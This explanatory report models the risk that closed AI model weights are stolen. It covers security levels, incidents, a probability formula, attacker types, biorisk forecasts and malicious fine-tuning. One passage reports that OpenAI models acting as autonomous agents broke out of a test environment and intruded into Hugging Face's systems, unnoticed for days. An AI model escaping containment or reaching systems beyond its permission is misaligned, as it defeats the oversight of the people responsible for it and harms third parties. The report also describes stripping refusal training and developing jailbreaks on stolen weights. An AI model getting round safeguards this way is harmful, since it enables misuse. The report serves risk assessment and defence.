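# Estimating the probability of AI model weight theft and including it in risk estimates

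## Model weights, theft and what a risk estimate for a closed model assumes

Model weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights, the numbers learned during training. Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consist mostly of weights. The weights start out as arbitrary values, and training repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output. The final values give the model its abilities, from translating a letter to writing software. They are stored in a very large file, which anyone with access to it can copy.

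*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why the file is worth so much. Building a leading model from scratch takes data, good researchers and an enormous amount of computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, and a thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

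The weights of a closed model stay with the developer and the companies that host it. Users send text to the developer's service and receive the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months, and Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, gives the usual view as three to six months. A thief who wants a better model than the open-weight ones therefore has to steal a closed model.

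### Safeguards that stay behind

Running the model as a service gives a developer several ways to stop people from misusing it. In refusal training, the developer trains the model further on examples of declining dangerous requests, which changes the weights so that the model usually declines them. Other safeguards are separate from the model. An input classifier checks each request before the model processes it, and an output classifier checks each answer before the user sees it. Staff and automated tools also monitor traffic for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as one customer collecting the steps of a chemical synthesis over twenty conversations. The developer can then ban the account.

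Most of these safeguards don't apply to stolen weights. The classifiers are separate software on the developer's servers, and the thief has no reason to rebuild them. The thief also doesn't need an account that the developer could ban, and the developer can't read any logs of how the thief uses the model.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so a thief who copies the weights copies it too. The same is true of many other safeguards, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. But whoever holds the weights can also change them. A thief can undo the refusal training by reversing the developer's examples, training the model on dangerous requests followed by helpful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites research showing that retraining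 on harmful examples can disable a model's safeguards.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less harmful knowledge for a thief to bring out. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can prevent hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although the model may also lose some useful abilities.

When the developer of a closed model finds a weakness, it can fix the model for every user at once, but the fix won't reach a stolen copy, and the developer cannot recall that copy. Bengio and colleagues conclude that stolen closed weights would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations". Closed models usually have more safeguards, but a company that relies on its classifiers has less reason to test beforehand what a hostile user could turn the model into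 than a company that plans to publish its weights. Such testing is uncommon even for open-weight models, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that, without safeguards, it might give a novice real help with a biological weapon. The developer adds refusal training and classifiers, hires testers to get around them, and sees the testers fail almost every time. It then writes that the risk of misuse is very low. Bengio and colleagues describe similar concerns at several companies, which added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out this kind of help. The developer's statement may well be true, but all the evidence for it concerns the model as the developer runs it. The tests therefore support the claim that the risk is very low only on the condition that the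 weights stay in the developer's control.

Some safety claims hold even if the weights are stolen, because they concern what the model can do without its safeguards. For example, OpenAI retrained its open-weight gpt-oss models as an attacker might and reported that they still fell short of its threshold for high capability. Claims of this kind hold only while the model is fairly weak.

### What counts as weight theft

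From here on, "weight theft" means that an unauthorised party obtains a usable copy of a model's weights through a break-in, an insider or a leak. It includes cases where an engineer who is authorised to open the file but not to share it passes it to a competitor. A copy is usable if it can be run, which excludes fragments and encrypted files without the key.

The definition excludes several related offences, most prominently distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 three US security agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA) accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation may do a developer serious commercial harm, but the original weights stay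 with the developer, and the imitator gets a different model whose abilities someone would have to measure separately. RAND included mimicry in its study, so its advice covers somewhat more than theft as defined here.

Stealing the techniques behind a model is also different from stealing its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of these techniques, which can leak in a conversation or from a glimpse of a screen. A thief who has them still has to pay for the training. Criminals who hijack a customer's account can use the model, but they don't obtain its weights. The model keeps running on the provider's machines, where the provider can cut them off.

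### Attackers and security levels

The probability of theft depends on who is attempting it. RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attacks in the class with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both sets of definitions.

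| Class, and the level that should stop it | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, SL2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
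| OC4, SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, but they don't fit the table's description of that class well. A disgruntled researcher has no million-dollar budget or ten-person team, but already has a badge and a login. The budgets for the top two classes also understate a state's resources, because they leave out the infrastructure and access it has built up over decades.

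Each level is much harder to reach than the one before. At SL2, the weights are stored only on servers, never on laptops, and the organisation logs every sensitive interaction with them. At SL3, fewer people have access, and they use the weights through software that makes copying difficult. An elite outside team also attacks the system to look for gaps. SL4 isolates the storage and adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit slows theft because the files are so large. At one megabyte per second, copying out a single terabyte takes more than eleven days, and the weights of a leading model can run to several terabytes. For SL5, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites with one-way data links, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

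None of the levels guarantees protection, and RAND words the definitions cautiously. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" attackers of class OC3. SL4 covers only *most* standard operations by leading states, and RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 of these a year across all its targets. SL5 is a level at which one "could plausibly" claim to stop most top-priority operations. RAND also warned that its lists of measures are starting points for security teams, not a complete standard. To build them, it interviewed 32 experts and had them judge how feasible 38 attack methods are for each class of attacker.

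The most recent information on where the leading developers stand on this scale comes from a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 about security reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the story's account that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (SL3), while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below it. The difference matters because SL3 is the first level that covers insiders and organised crime, so a company just short of it may have gaps against those attackers as well as against states. *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026), an Israeli news report on the reviews, warns that better protection could cost the companies heavily. All of these reports are second-hand and rely on anonymous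 sources, so they are better evidence that the companies are not secure against states than that they are at any exact level.

### The public record

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, but they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems.

This appears to conflict with RAND's remark that in at least one case, and arguably two, someone had "irreversibly leaked" one of the most capable models of its time. Judging by its references, RAND meant Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Leaks count as theft under the definition above, so the count is not strictly zero. But Meta had already been giving its weights to approved researchers rather than keeping them behind a monitored service. At the end of 2025, there was still no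 publicly known theft of a leading model whose developer was trying to keep the weights to itself.

It appears to have stayed there through early December 2026, although there were some near misses that year. The closest was at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. It first reported no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 9 November it revised this, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, specifies that these included incomplete model weights. Intruders had also got in a second time, through an outside cloud provider, and reached the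 company's development machines on 24 October. Investigators attributed the first attack to a well-known criminal group that was after money, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and an incomplete model is probably not usable, so the case does not change the count. It is still instructive because the attackers were criminals rather than spies, and they targeted a host, which is where many companies keep their weights. The company also took about a month to discover that the attackers had reached model files, so an early assurance that the models are safe deserves limited trust.

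Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion into the company, which runs a large online library of AI models. The intrusion was carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent system, which reached some internal datasets and credentials. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's own models, which had broken out of a closed test environment, and Perrigo writes that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. Hugging Face did not report any theft of weights. But if a leading developer can miss unauthorised activity on that scale for days, it might also be slow to notice a patient thief copying its weights.

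Most long-running state intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, according to RAND, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might too. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has stolen a leading closed model and posted it online, since people would have noticed, but much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has a copy.

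A risk estimate that covers only the model in its developer's hands leaves out theft, which we cannot rule out from the record. How large is the risk from a closed model once the estimate allows for theft?

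## The formula that combines risk with and without theft

Putting theft into a risk estimate takes three numbers. The closed risk, R_c, is the probability that a defined harm happens within a set period if nobody steals the weights. The open risk, R_o, is the probability of the same harm in the same period if someone steals them and runs the model without the developer's safeguards. The theft probability, p, is the chance of at least one theft in the period. The total risk, R, is then:

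R = (1 − p)R_c + pR_o

The formula comes from the law of total probability. Harm happens either in a period with a theft or in a period without one, so its total probability is the sum of the probabilities of those two cases. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The first term is therefore the chance of no theft, 1 − p, times the chance of harm in that case, R_c. The second term is the chance of a theft, p, times the chance of harm after one.

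Suppose, as a made-up example, that for the coming year R_c is 0.1%, R_o is 2% and p is 5%. In 10,000 versions of that year, someone would steal the weights in 500, and harm would happen in 2% of those, or 10. Harm would happen in 0.1% of the other 9,500, or 9.5. The total is 19.5 harmful years out of 10,000, a risk of 0.195%. A developer that published only R_c would be reporting about half of the total risk, even though its weights are safe in 95% of cases.

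Another way to write the formula is R = R_c + p(R_o − R_c), where the second term is the risk that theft adds. Here theft adds 5% of 1.9 percentage points, or 0.095 points.

### What the three numbers must have in common

R_c and R_o have to describe the same harm. If R_c is the chance that someone uses the model in an attack that kills 1,000 people, R_o can't be the chance that a novice completes a difficult laboratory procedure with its help. A developer worried about several harms needs a separate calculation for each, with the same p but different values of R_c and R_o.

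R_c and R_o must also either both include or both exclude attacks that would happen without any AI model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) subtracts the risk that would exist if the developer had not deployed its AI assistant at all. An estimate that does the same has to subtract that risk from both R_c and R_o.

The two cases must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. Theft and no theft meet this condition because in any period someone either obtains a usable copy of the weights or doesn't. The developer's service will probably keep running after a theft, so R_o has to include harm through both the service and the stolen copy.

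The formula also works with expected harm, such as average deaths per year, instead of the probability of one event. Clymer and colleagues use expected harm to show how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. The developer pays testers to get around the safeguards and records how long they take. Experts estimate how many novices attempt an attack each year, how much time they spend, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. The developer uses the test results and estimates to calculate the expected harm per year, then compares it with a threshold.

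That result is a closed risk. To reach it, the developer first estimates the risk from a version of the assistant that answers every request. This earlier estimate could serve as a rough starting point for R_o, and the developer would then need only p to calculate the total. Instead, the example includes a claim that the safeguards will stay in place, supported partly by the judgement that no outsider seems likely to be "motivated and capable of removing safeguards". This effectively sets p close to zero. That simplification is reasonable in a paper about testing safeguards, but a real developer would have to defend it, which would be difficult given the reports that two leading companies are vulnerable to state hackers.

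Security engineers have used a similar calculation for physical sites. Jaeger's *Engineered Surety Using the Risk Equation (EnSURE)* describes an approach from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States that multiplies the likelihood of an attack by the chance that the protection fails and by the consequence. The product of the first two factors corresponds to p, and the whole product resembles pR_o. Sandia's equation has no term for harm when no attack succeeds. A risk estimate for a closed AI model needs one, because people can also misuse the model through the developer's own service.

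### Break-even and the largest tolerable theft probability

At some value of p, theft contributes exactly as much to the total as everything else. To find this break-even theft probability, set the two terms equal, so that (1 − p)R_c = pR_o. Adding pR_c to both sides gives R_c = p(R_c + R_o), and so:

break-even p = R_c / (R_c + R_o)

In the example, this threshold is 0.1 divided by 2.1, or 4.8%. If p is higher, most of the risk comes from the theft case, which the developer left out.

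The break-even probability depends only on the ratio between the two risks. It is 1 in 21 if the model is 20 times as dangerous when stolen, and 1 in 101 if it is 100 times as dangerous. Better safeguards can therefore lower the break-even probability. If the developer in the example improves its classifiers and cuts R_c by a factor of ten, to 0.01%, the break-even probability drops to 0.5%. With p still at 5%, the total risk falls only from 0.195% to about 0.11%, because the classifiers don't reduce the risk from a stolen copy.

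Whether a given total is acceptable is a separate matter, and answering it takes a risk limit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. Call this limit T. The total stays within it as long as R_c + p(R_o − R_c) is no more than T, which means that:

largest tolerable p = (T − R_c) / (R_o − R_c)

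With a limit of 0.3% a year, the example gives 0.2 divided by 1.9, or 10.5%. The calculation is useful only if the limit T lies between the closed risk R_c and the open risk R_o. If the closed risk alone is above the limit, even perfect security won't bring the total under it. If the open risk is below the limit, the developer could publish the weights and still comply.

A limit needs a stated unit of exposure, just as the risks do. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry uses two limits. A risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. An AI developer with two limits would get two values of p. If it treated 0.3% as unacceptable and 0.15% as low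 enough to need no further work, the 0.15% limit would allow a theft probability of only 2.6%.

Koessler and colleagues warn that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable for a limit of this kind to settle decisions alone. They recommend using the limit to help set capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that trigger extra safety measures. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers still mostly rely on capability thresholds. The T in the formula therefore usually has no official value. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out safety margins. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a margin that allows for, among other things, someone circumventing or deactivating the safeguards.

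Theft is one way to deactivate a model's safeguards. In the formula, T − R_c is the difference between the risk limit and the risk without theft. Dividing it by R_o − R_c, the risk that theft would add, gives the highest probability of theft that keeps overall risk within the limit. If a developer lets the risk without theft rise to the limit, any chance of theft pushes overall risk above it.

### The same structure in *Probing the Improbable*

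The formula has a close relative in work on catastrophic risk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. The argument could rest on a bad theory or a bad model, or someone could have made a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

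P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

If the chance of a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in 1,000, the second term is one in a million and the total is about 1,000 times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong. Similarly, in the theft example, a bit more than half of all harmful years include a theft.

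The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. The analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to estimate that the chance of a disaster involving an exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

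Like the report's figure, a closed risk estimate depends on a condition that it does not test, and the correction matters most when the estimate is very low. In the worked example, R_c is already 0.1%, so theft only doubles the total. If R_c were one in a million and p and R_o stayed the same, the total would be about 0.1%, roughly 1,000 times R_c.

Ord and colleagues also work backwards from a risk limit, as in the calculation of the largest tolerable p. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, they suppose people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from a disaster that would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability of a flaw times the probability of disaster given a flaw must then be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the probability of a flaw is one in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say nobody has much idea what the second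 probability is.

The comparison fails there because people can study R_o directly. A developer can switch off a model's safeguards and measure what it can do, but nobody can test what would happen if a physics argument contained an unknown mistake that mattered. Estimates of R_o are still uncertain, but some evidence supports them.

A flaw in an argument can also mean that the true risk is either higher or lower than the estimate. Ord and colleagues reply to this objection that when the original figure is extremely low, almost any alternative will be higher. That's true on average, but fixing the gap in the Brookhaven argument lowered the estimate, to less than one in a trillion a year. Theft raises risk more consistently, because it gives at least one more person access to the model without safeguards and takes nothing away from anyone who was already misusing the service.

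A flaw in the argument and theft also have different remedies. A flaw is present from the start, and a second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it less worrying. Theft is an event that may or may not happen, and a developer can make it less likely by spending money on security. A second argument that the classifiers work would make R_c more credible but would not change p. An argument that the model is too weak to cause the harm even without safeguards would help with theft, because it lowers R_o.

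A careful estimate needs both corrections, because R_c, R_o and p all rest on arguments that may be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, separate the probability stated in a safety claim from the confidence the argument for it deserves. They examined a small part of an argument about cyberattacks, which had seven components that all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming the components were independent. If one of seven such components were "nobody will steal the weights", and the chance of theft were 5%, overall confidence would fall to about 91% with the other six at 99.3%.

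### Theft rates and periods

A theft probability means little without a period, since 5% in a month is far worse than 5% in a decade. The simplest way to move between periods is to assume a constant theft rate, λ, so that the danger in any given week is the same however long the weights have been safe. Engineers use this model for the failure of equipment, and NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the formula. Over a period of length t:

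p = 1 − exp(−λt)

With a rate of 0.1 thefts per year, p is 9.5% over one year, 18.1% over two and 39.3% over five. These values are lower than λt because λt is the expected number of thefts, which includes repeat thefts, while p is the probability of at least one. The rate is unlikely to stay constant. It may jump when a new model makes the weights more valuable, and fall when the company improves its security.

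Timing is also a problem because R_o covers the whole period, but a theft can happen at any point in it. If someone steals the weights at the end of June, only half of the year remains for the stolen copy to do harm. The simple formula treats the copy as if it had been available since January, so it overstates the harm within the year. It also leaves out the harm the copy does after December.

The expected open time corrects the first of these errors. It is the average length of time within the period during which a thief has the weights, counting years without a theft as zero:

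expected open time = t − (1 − exp(−λt)) / λ

For a rate of 0.1 over one year, this comes to 0.048 years, or about two and a half weeks. That is roughly half of p, because a theft happens on average about halfway through the year. If harm builds up evenly over time, and R_c and R_o are still 0.1% and 2% a year, the total risk for the first year is about 0.19%. The simple formula with p at 9.5% gives 0.28%.

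The second error grows over time, because a stolen copy can still be used after the year ends. The next table covers the same model over three years, assuming it stays equally dangerous.

| Year | Chance that someone has stolen the weights by the end of the year | Expected open time during the year | Risk of harm during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.048 years | 0.19% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.139 years | 0.36% |
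| 3 | 25.9% | 0.221 years | 0.52% |

By the third year, the risk is more than five times what it would be without theft, although the rate of theft has not changed. An estimate for a model that has been on a company's servers for two years should therefore start with some chance that a thief already has it. A developer deciding how much to spend on security this year could instead count all the harm that a theft this year would cause, including harm in later years. Either method is fine as long as whoever makes the estimate says which one they used.

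A theft also takes time to cause harm. The thief has to set up computers and remove the refusal training, and whoever misuses the model then has to plan an attack. Clymer and colleagues simulate a similar case, in which a sudden discovery lets every user get past a deployed assistant's safeguards. In their example, the yearly risk takes three months to rise above the threshold, and the hypothetical developer acts in time because it promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. A developer whose weights have been stolen can't restrict access to the copy, so the same three months would only postpone the harm. If a stolen copy did nothing for its first three months, the effective open time in year one would fall from 0.048 to 0.027 years, and the rest of the danger would move into later years.

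### One developer or any developer

Analysts also have to specify whose weights a theft probability covers. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of losing their weights this year, the chance that all five keep them is 0.95^5, or 77.4%, so the chance of at least one theft is 22.6%. A single developer with a 5% chance each year has the same 22.6% chance of at least one theft over five years.

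A company assessing its own model needs its own 5%, while a government that wants to know whether anyone will steal a leading model needs the 22.6%. The two are easy to confuse, particularly with forecasts, because a question such as "Will anyone steal a frontier model's weights by the end of next year?" covers every developer. In the worked example, using 22.6% in the formula for one company would give a total of 0.53% instead of the correct 0.195%.

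Real developers don't all have the same security, and the weakest can account for most of the combined figure. If four developers each have a 2% chance of theft and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of at least one theft is 26.2%. Eliminating the risk at the first four would lower the combined chance only to 20%.

Thefts may not be independent either. Several developers might keep weights with the same cloud provider or use the same vulnerable software, and a state that finds a way into one company may try it on the next. If the five developers at 5% each could be robbed only through a shared weakness that exposed all five at once, the chance of at least one theft would be 5%, but any theft would take all five models.

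## How much risk a stolen copy adds

The risk from a stolen copy depends partly on how many people can use it, what they want from it and how much computing power they have. The examples so far have left this out by setting the open risk, R_o, at 2% no matter who steals the weights. People who call a poorly secured closed model "effectively open" make a similar assumption, that theft is equivalent to publication. Theft does defeat the safeguards as publication would, since a competent thief can remove the refusal training and nobody can recall the copy.

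### Who can use a stolen copy

An intelligence service would probably keep the theft secret and the weights to itself, since disclosure would alert the developer and publishing the weights would give every rival the same advantage. The users would be the state's own analysts, hackers and weapons researchers, and perhaps a few favoured companies, so a lone novice who wants help with a pathogen would gain nothing. Those users would have data centres to run the model and engineers to retrain it.

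A criminal group would be more likely to sell access. It could run the model on rented or hijacked servers and charge a monthly fee, so customers would need neither hardware nor expertise. Most would presumably want help with fraud or ransomware, but the group would have little reason to check what else they asked for. Police could end the service by seizing the servers, as long as nobody had passed on the weights. The group might also demand a ransom from the developer and publish the weights if the developer refused to pay, as ransomware gangs already do with other stolen data.

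After a public leak, anyone can download the file, but running it is harder. A model of several terabytes needs the combined memory of many specialised chips, so most people couldn't run it at home, at least until someone produced a smaller, less precise version. Users of an open-weight model can pay a commercial host to run it, but reputable hosts would probably refuse to run a stolen model, so a leaked model would be somewhat less accessible than an officially released one.

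Having to remove the safeguards would not slow people down much after a leak, because only one skilled person has to do it and share the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025), an OpenAI study, notes that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

### Adding up the thieves

The formula can take these differences into account if each kind of theft gets its own probability and its own open risk. The single term pR_o then becomes a sum:

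R = (1 − p)R_c + p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + p₃R₃

The three theft probabilities must add up to p, so a year in which both a state and a criminal group steal the model should count only once, under whichever theft gives more people access. The next table uses made-up numbers for one year, and the harm is a biological attack by a small group.

| What happens to the weights | Chance of this theft | Chance of harm if it happens | Contribution to the total |
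|---|---|---|---|
| A state keeps them secret | 8% | 0.3% | 0.024% |
| A criminal group sells access | 1% | 1% | 0.010% |
| Someone leaks them publicly | 1% | 2% | 0.020% |
| Any theft | 10% | 0.54% on average | 0.054% |

If R_c is 0.1%, as before, the years without theft add 0.09% to the 0.054% from years with theft, for a total of 0.144%. That is 0.044 percentage points more than if theft never happened. Treating every theft as a public leak would raise the contribution from years with theft to 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, nearly four times as much, and the total to 0.29%.

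The public leak contributes almost as much as the state theft, although it is only an eighth as likely. A developer worried about this harm therefore has good reason to care whether a state could keep its copy secure. A spy might sell it, or another country might steal it in turn. If the 0.3% leaves out these possibilities, and one in ten secret copies leaks early enough to be as dangerous as a public leak, the risk after a state theft rises to 0.47%, and the contribution from all thefts rises from 0.054% to about 0.068%.

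These probabilities are hard to estimate because evaluators rarely break misuse down by who is responsible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that describing potential attackers in more detail is an underexplored part of the field.

### Harms that come from a state

Secret theft by a state looks fairly harmless in the table because the table covers an attack that states can usually carry out without a stolen model. Other harms come mainly from states. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, US officials and lawmakers fear that China could use powerful AI for surveillance, cyber operations and military decisions.

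Suppose the harm is instead a cyberattack by the state in question that causes $10 billion of damage, with a probability of 1% a year without theft and 3% if the state has the model. A public leak would also give the state the model, while a theft by criminals who kept control of it would not change the probability. With the same theft probabilities as before, 8% for secret theft by the state and 1% for a public leak, theft adds 0.18 percentage points to the annual risk (8% of 2 points plus 1% of 2 points). Secret theft by the state accounts for 89% of that increase, compared with 36% of what theft adds to the risk of a biological attack.

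How much a stolen model adds to the risk of cyberattacks depends heavily on when it is stolen. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of how it decides whether to publish a model, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to prepare their defences. A state that stole such a model at that stage could look for the same vulnerabilities before anyone had fixed them.

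The weights would also help a thief attack the developer's own service. Thinking Machines notes that researchers studying open weights learned how easily people can get around refusal training, for instance with specially optimised strings of text. A state with a stolen copy could develop such tricks in private, without making requests that the developer might notice, and then try them on the version that customers use. R_o should include this risk too.

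Some consequences don't fit the formula easily. A state might use a stolen model to monitor its own population more closely or to help its companies catch up commercially. These changes are gradual, so they are hard to express as the probability of a defined harm. A developer can estimate their expected size instead, or list them separately, but a figure for biological misuse won't include them.

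### What experts expect

Estimates of R_c and R_o for biological attacks rest largely on expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that cybersecurity specialists can consult decades of incident data, whereas the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero.

The most relevant survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the baseline probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked on both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Participants then revised their estimates for a series of hypothetical AI abilities and precautions.

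The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if two kinds of precaution were also in place. Frontier models would have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The law would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

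Theft would undo only the first precaution, the model's safeguards, so 0.4% and 1.25% are not the right pair of values for R_c and R_o. Someone with a stolen model might still need to order DNA, and the supplier would still check the order. If screening is in force, the risk after a public leak is between 0.4% and 1.25%. If it isn't, 1.25% is a reasonable figure for R_o, but R_c must be higher than 0.4% because the model's safeguards would be the only precaution. In both cases theft adds at most 0.85 percentage points, assuming that neither precaution does any harm. The 0.4% figure reflects both precautions together, so we can't use it to work out how much of the improvement comes from the safeguards that a thief could remove.

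Williams and colleagues also asked about a different kind of change, one that would affect every frontier model at once. A secret copy in one country would not make all closed models open, so even the upper limit of 0.85 points applies only to something like a public leak.

Such forecasts may become outdated quickly. In the same study, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

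That does not necessarily mean the risk had already increased fivefold, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial that tested practical laboratory skill directly. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. All of them had internet access, and half also had the language models of summer 2025, some of which ran without their biosecurity safeguards. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

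Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict the outcome. The median forecast was 27% with AI and 12% without it. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40% and 30%, and generalist forecasters' were the closest, at 16% and 8%. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the researchers asked them to imagine a later trial in which half of the novices with AI succeeded, their median was 1.3%, close to the earlier study's 1.25%.

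The forecasters disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, although this narrowed after people saw the results and each other's answers. The trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026, but it is a good reason to be cautious about converting test scores into risk. It also shows how to get better evidence for R_o. A developer could repeat the experiment with its newest model, giving one group the normal service and another the model without safeguards.

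A few researchers have tried to make the conversion explicit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses capability tests to estimate annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject-matter experts and five leading forecasters reviewed it and arrived at similar medians, but all the forecasts were very uncertain.

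### Testing a model without its safeguards

A developer can test what a thief could do with its model by modifying the model as a thief might. Companies already do this before they publish weights. Wallace and colleagues used a method they call malicious fine-tuning to try to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

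"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" considers an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That description fits a well-funded thief fairly well. The researchers first removed an open-weight model's refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to near 0%, and the model kept its general abilities.

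To improve the model's performance in biology, they trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, some of which asked it to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. On a test covering the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the experts' score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about R_o. The retrained model still did worse than experts at debugging protocols.

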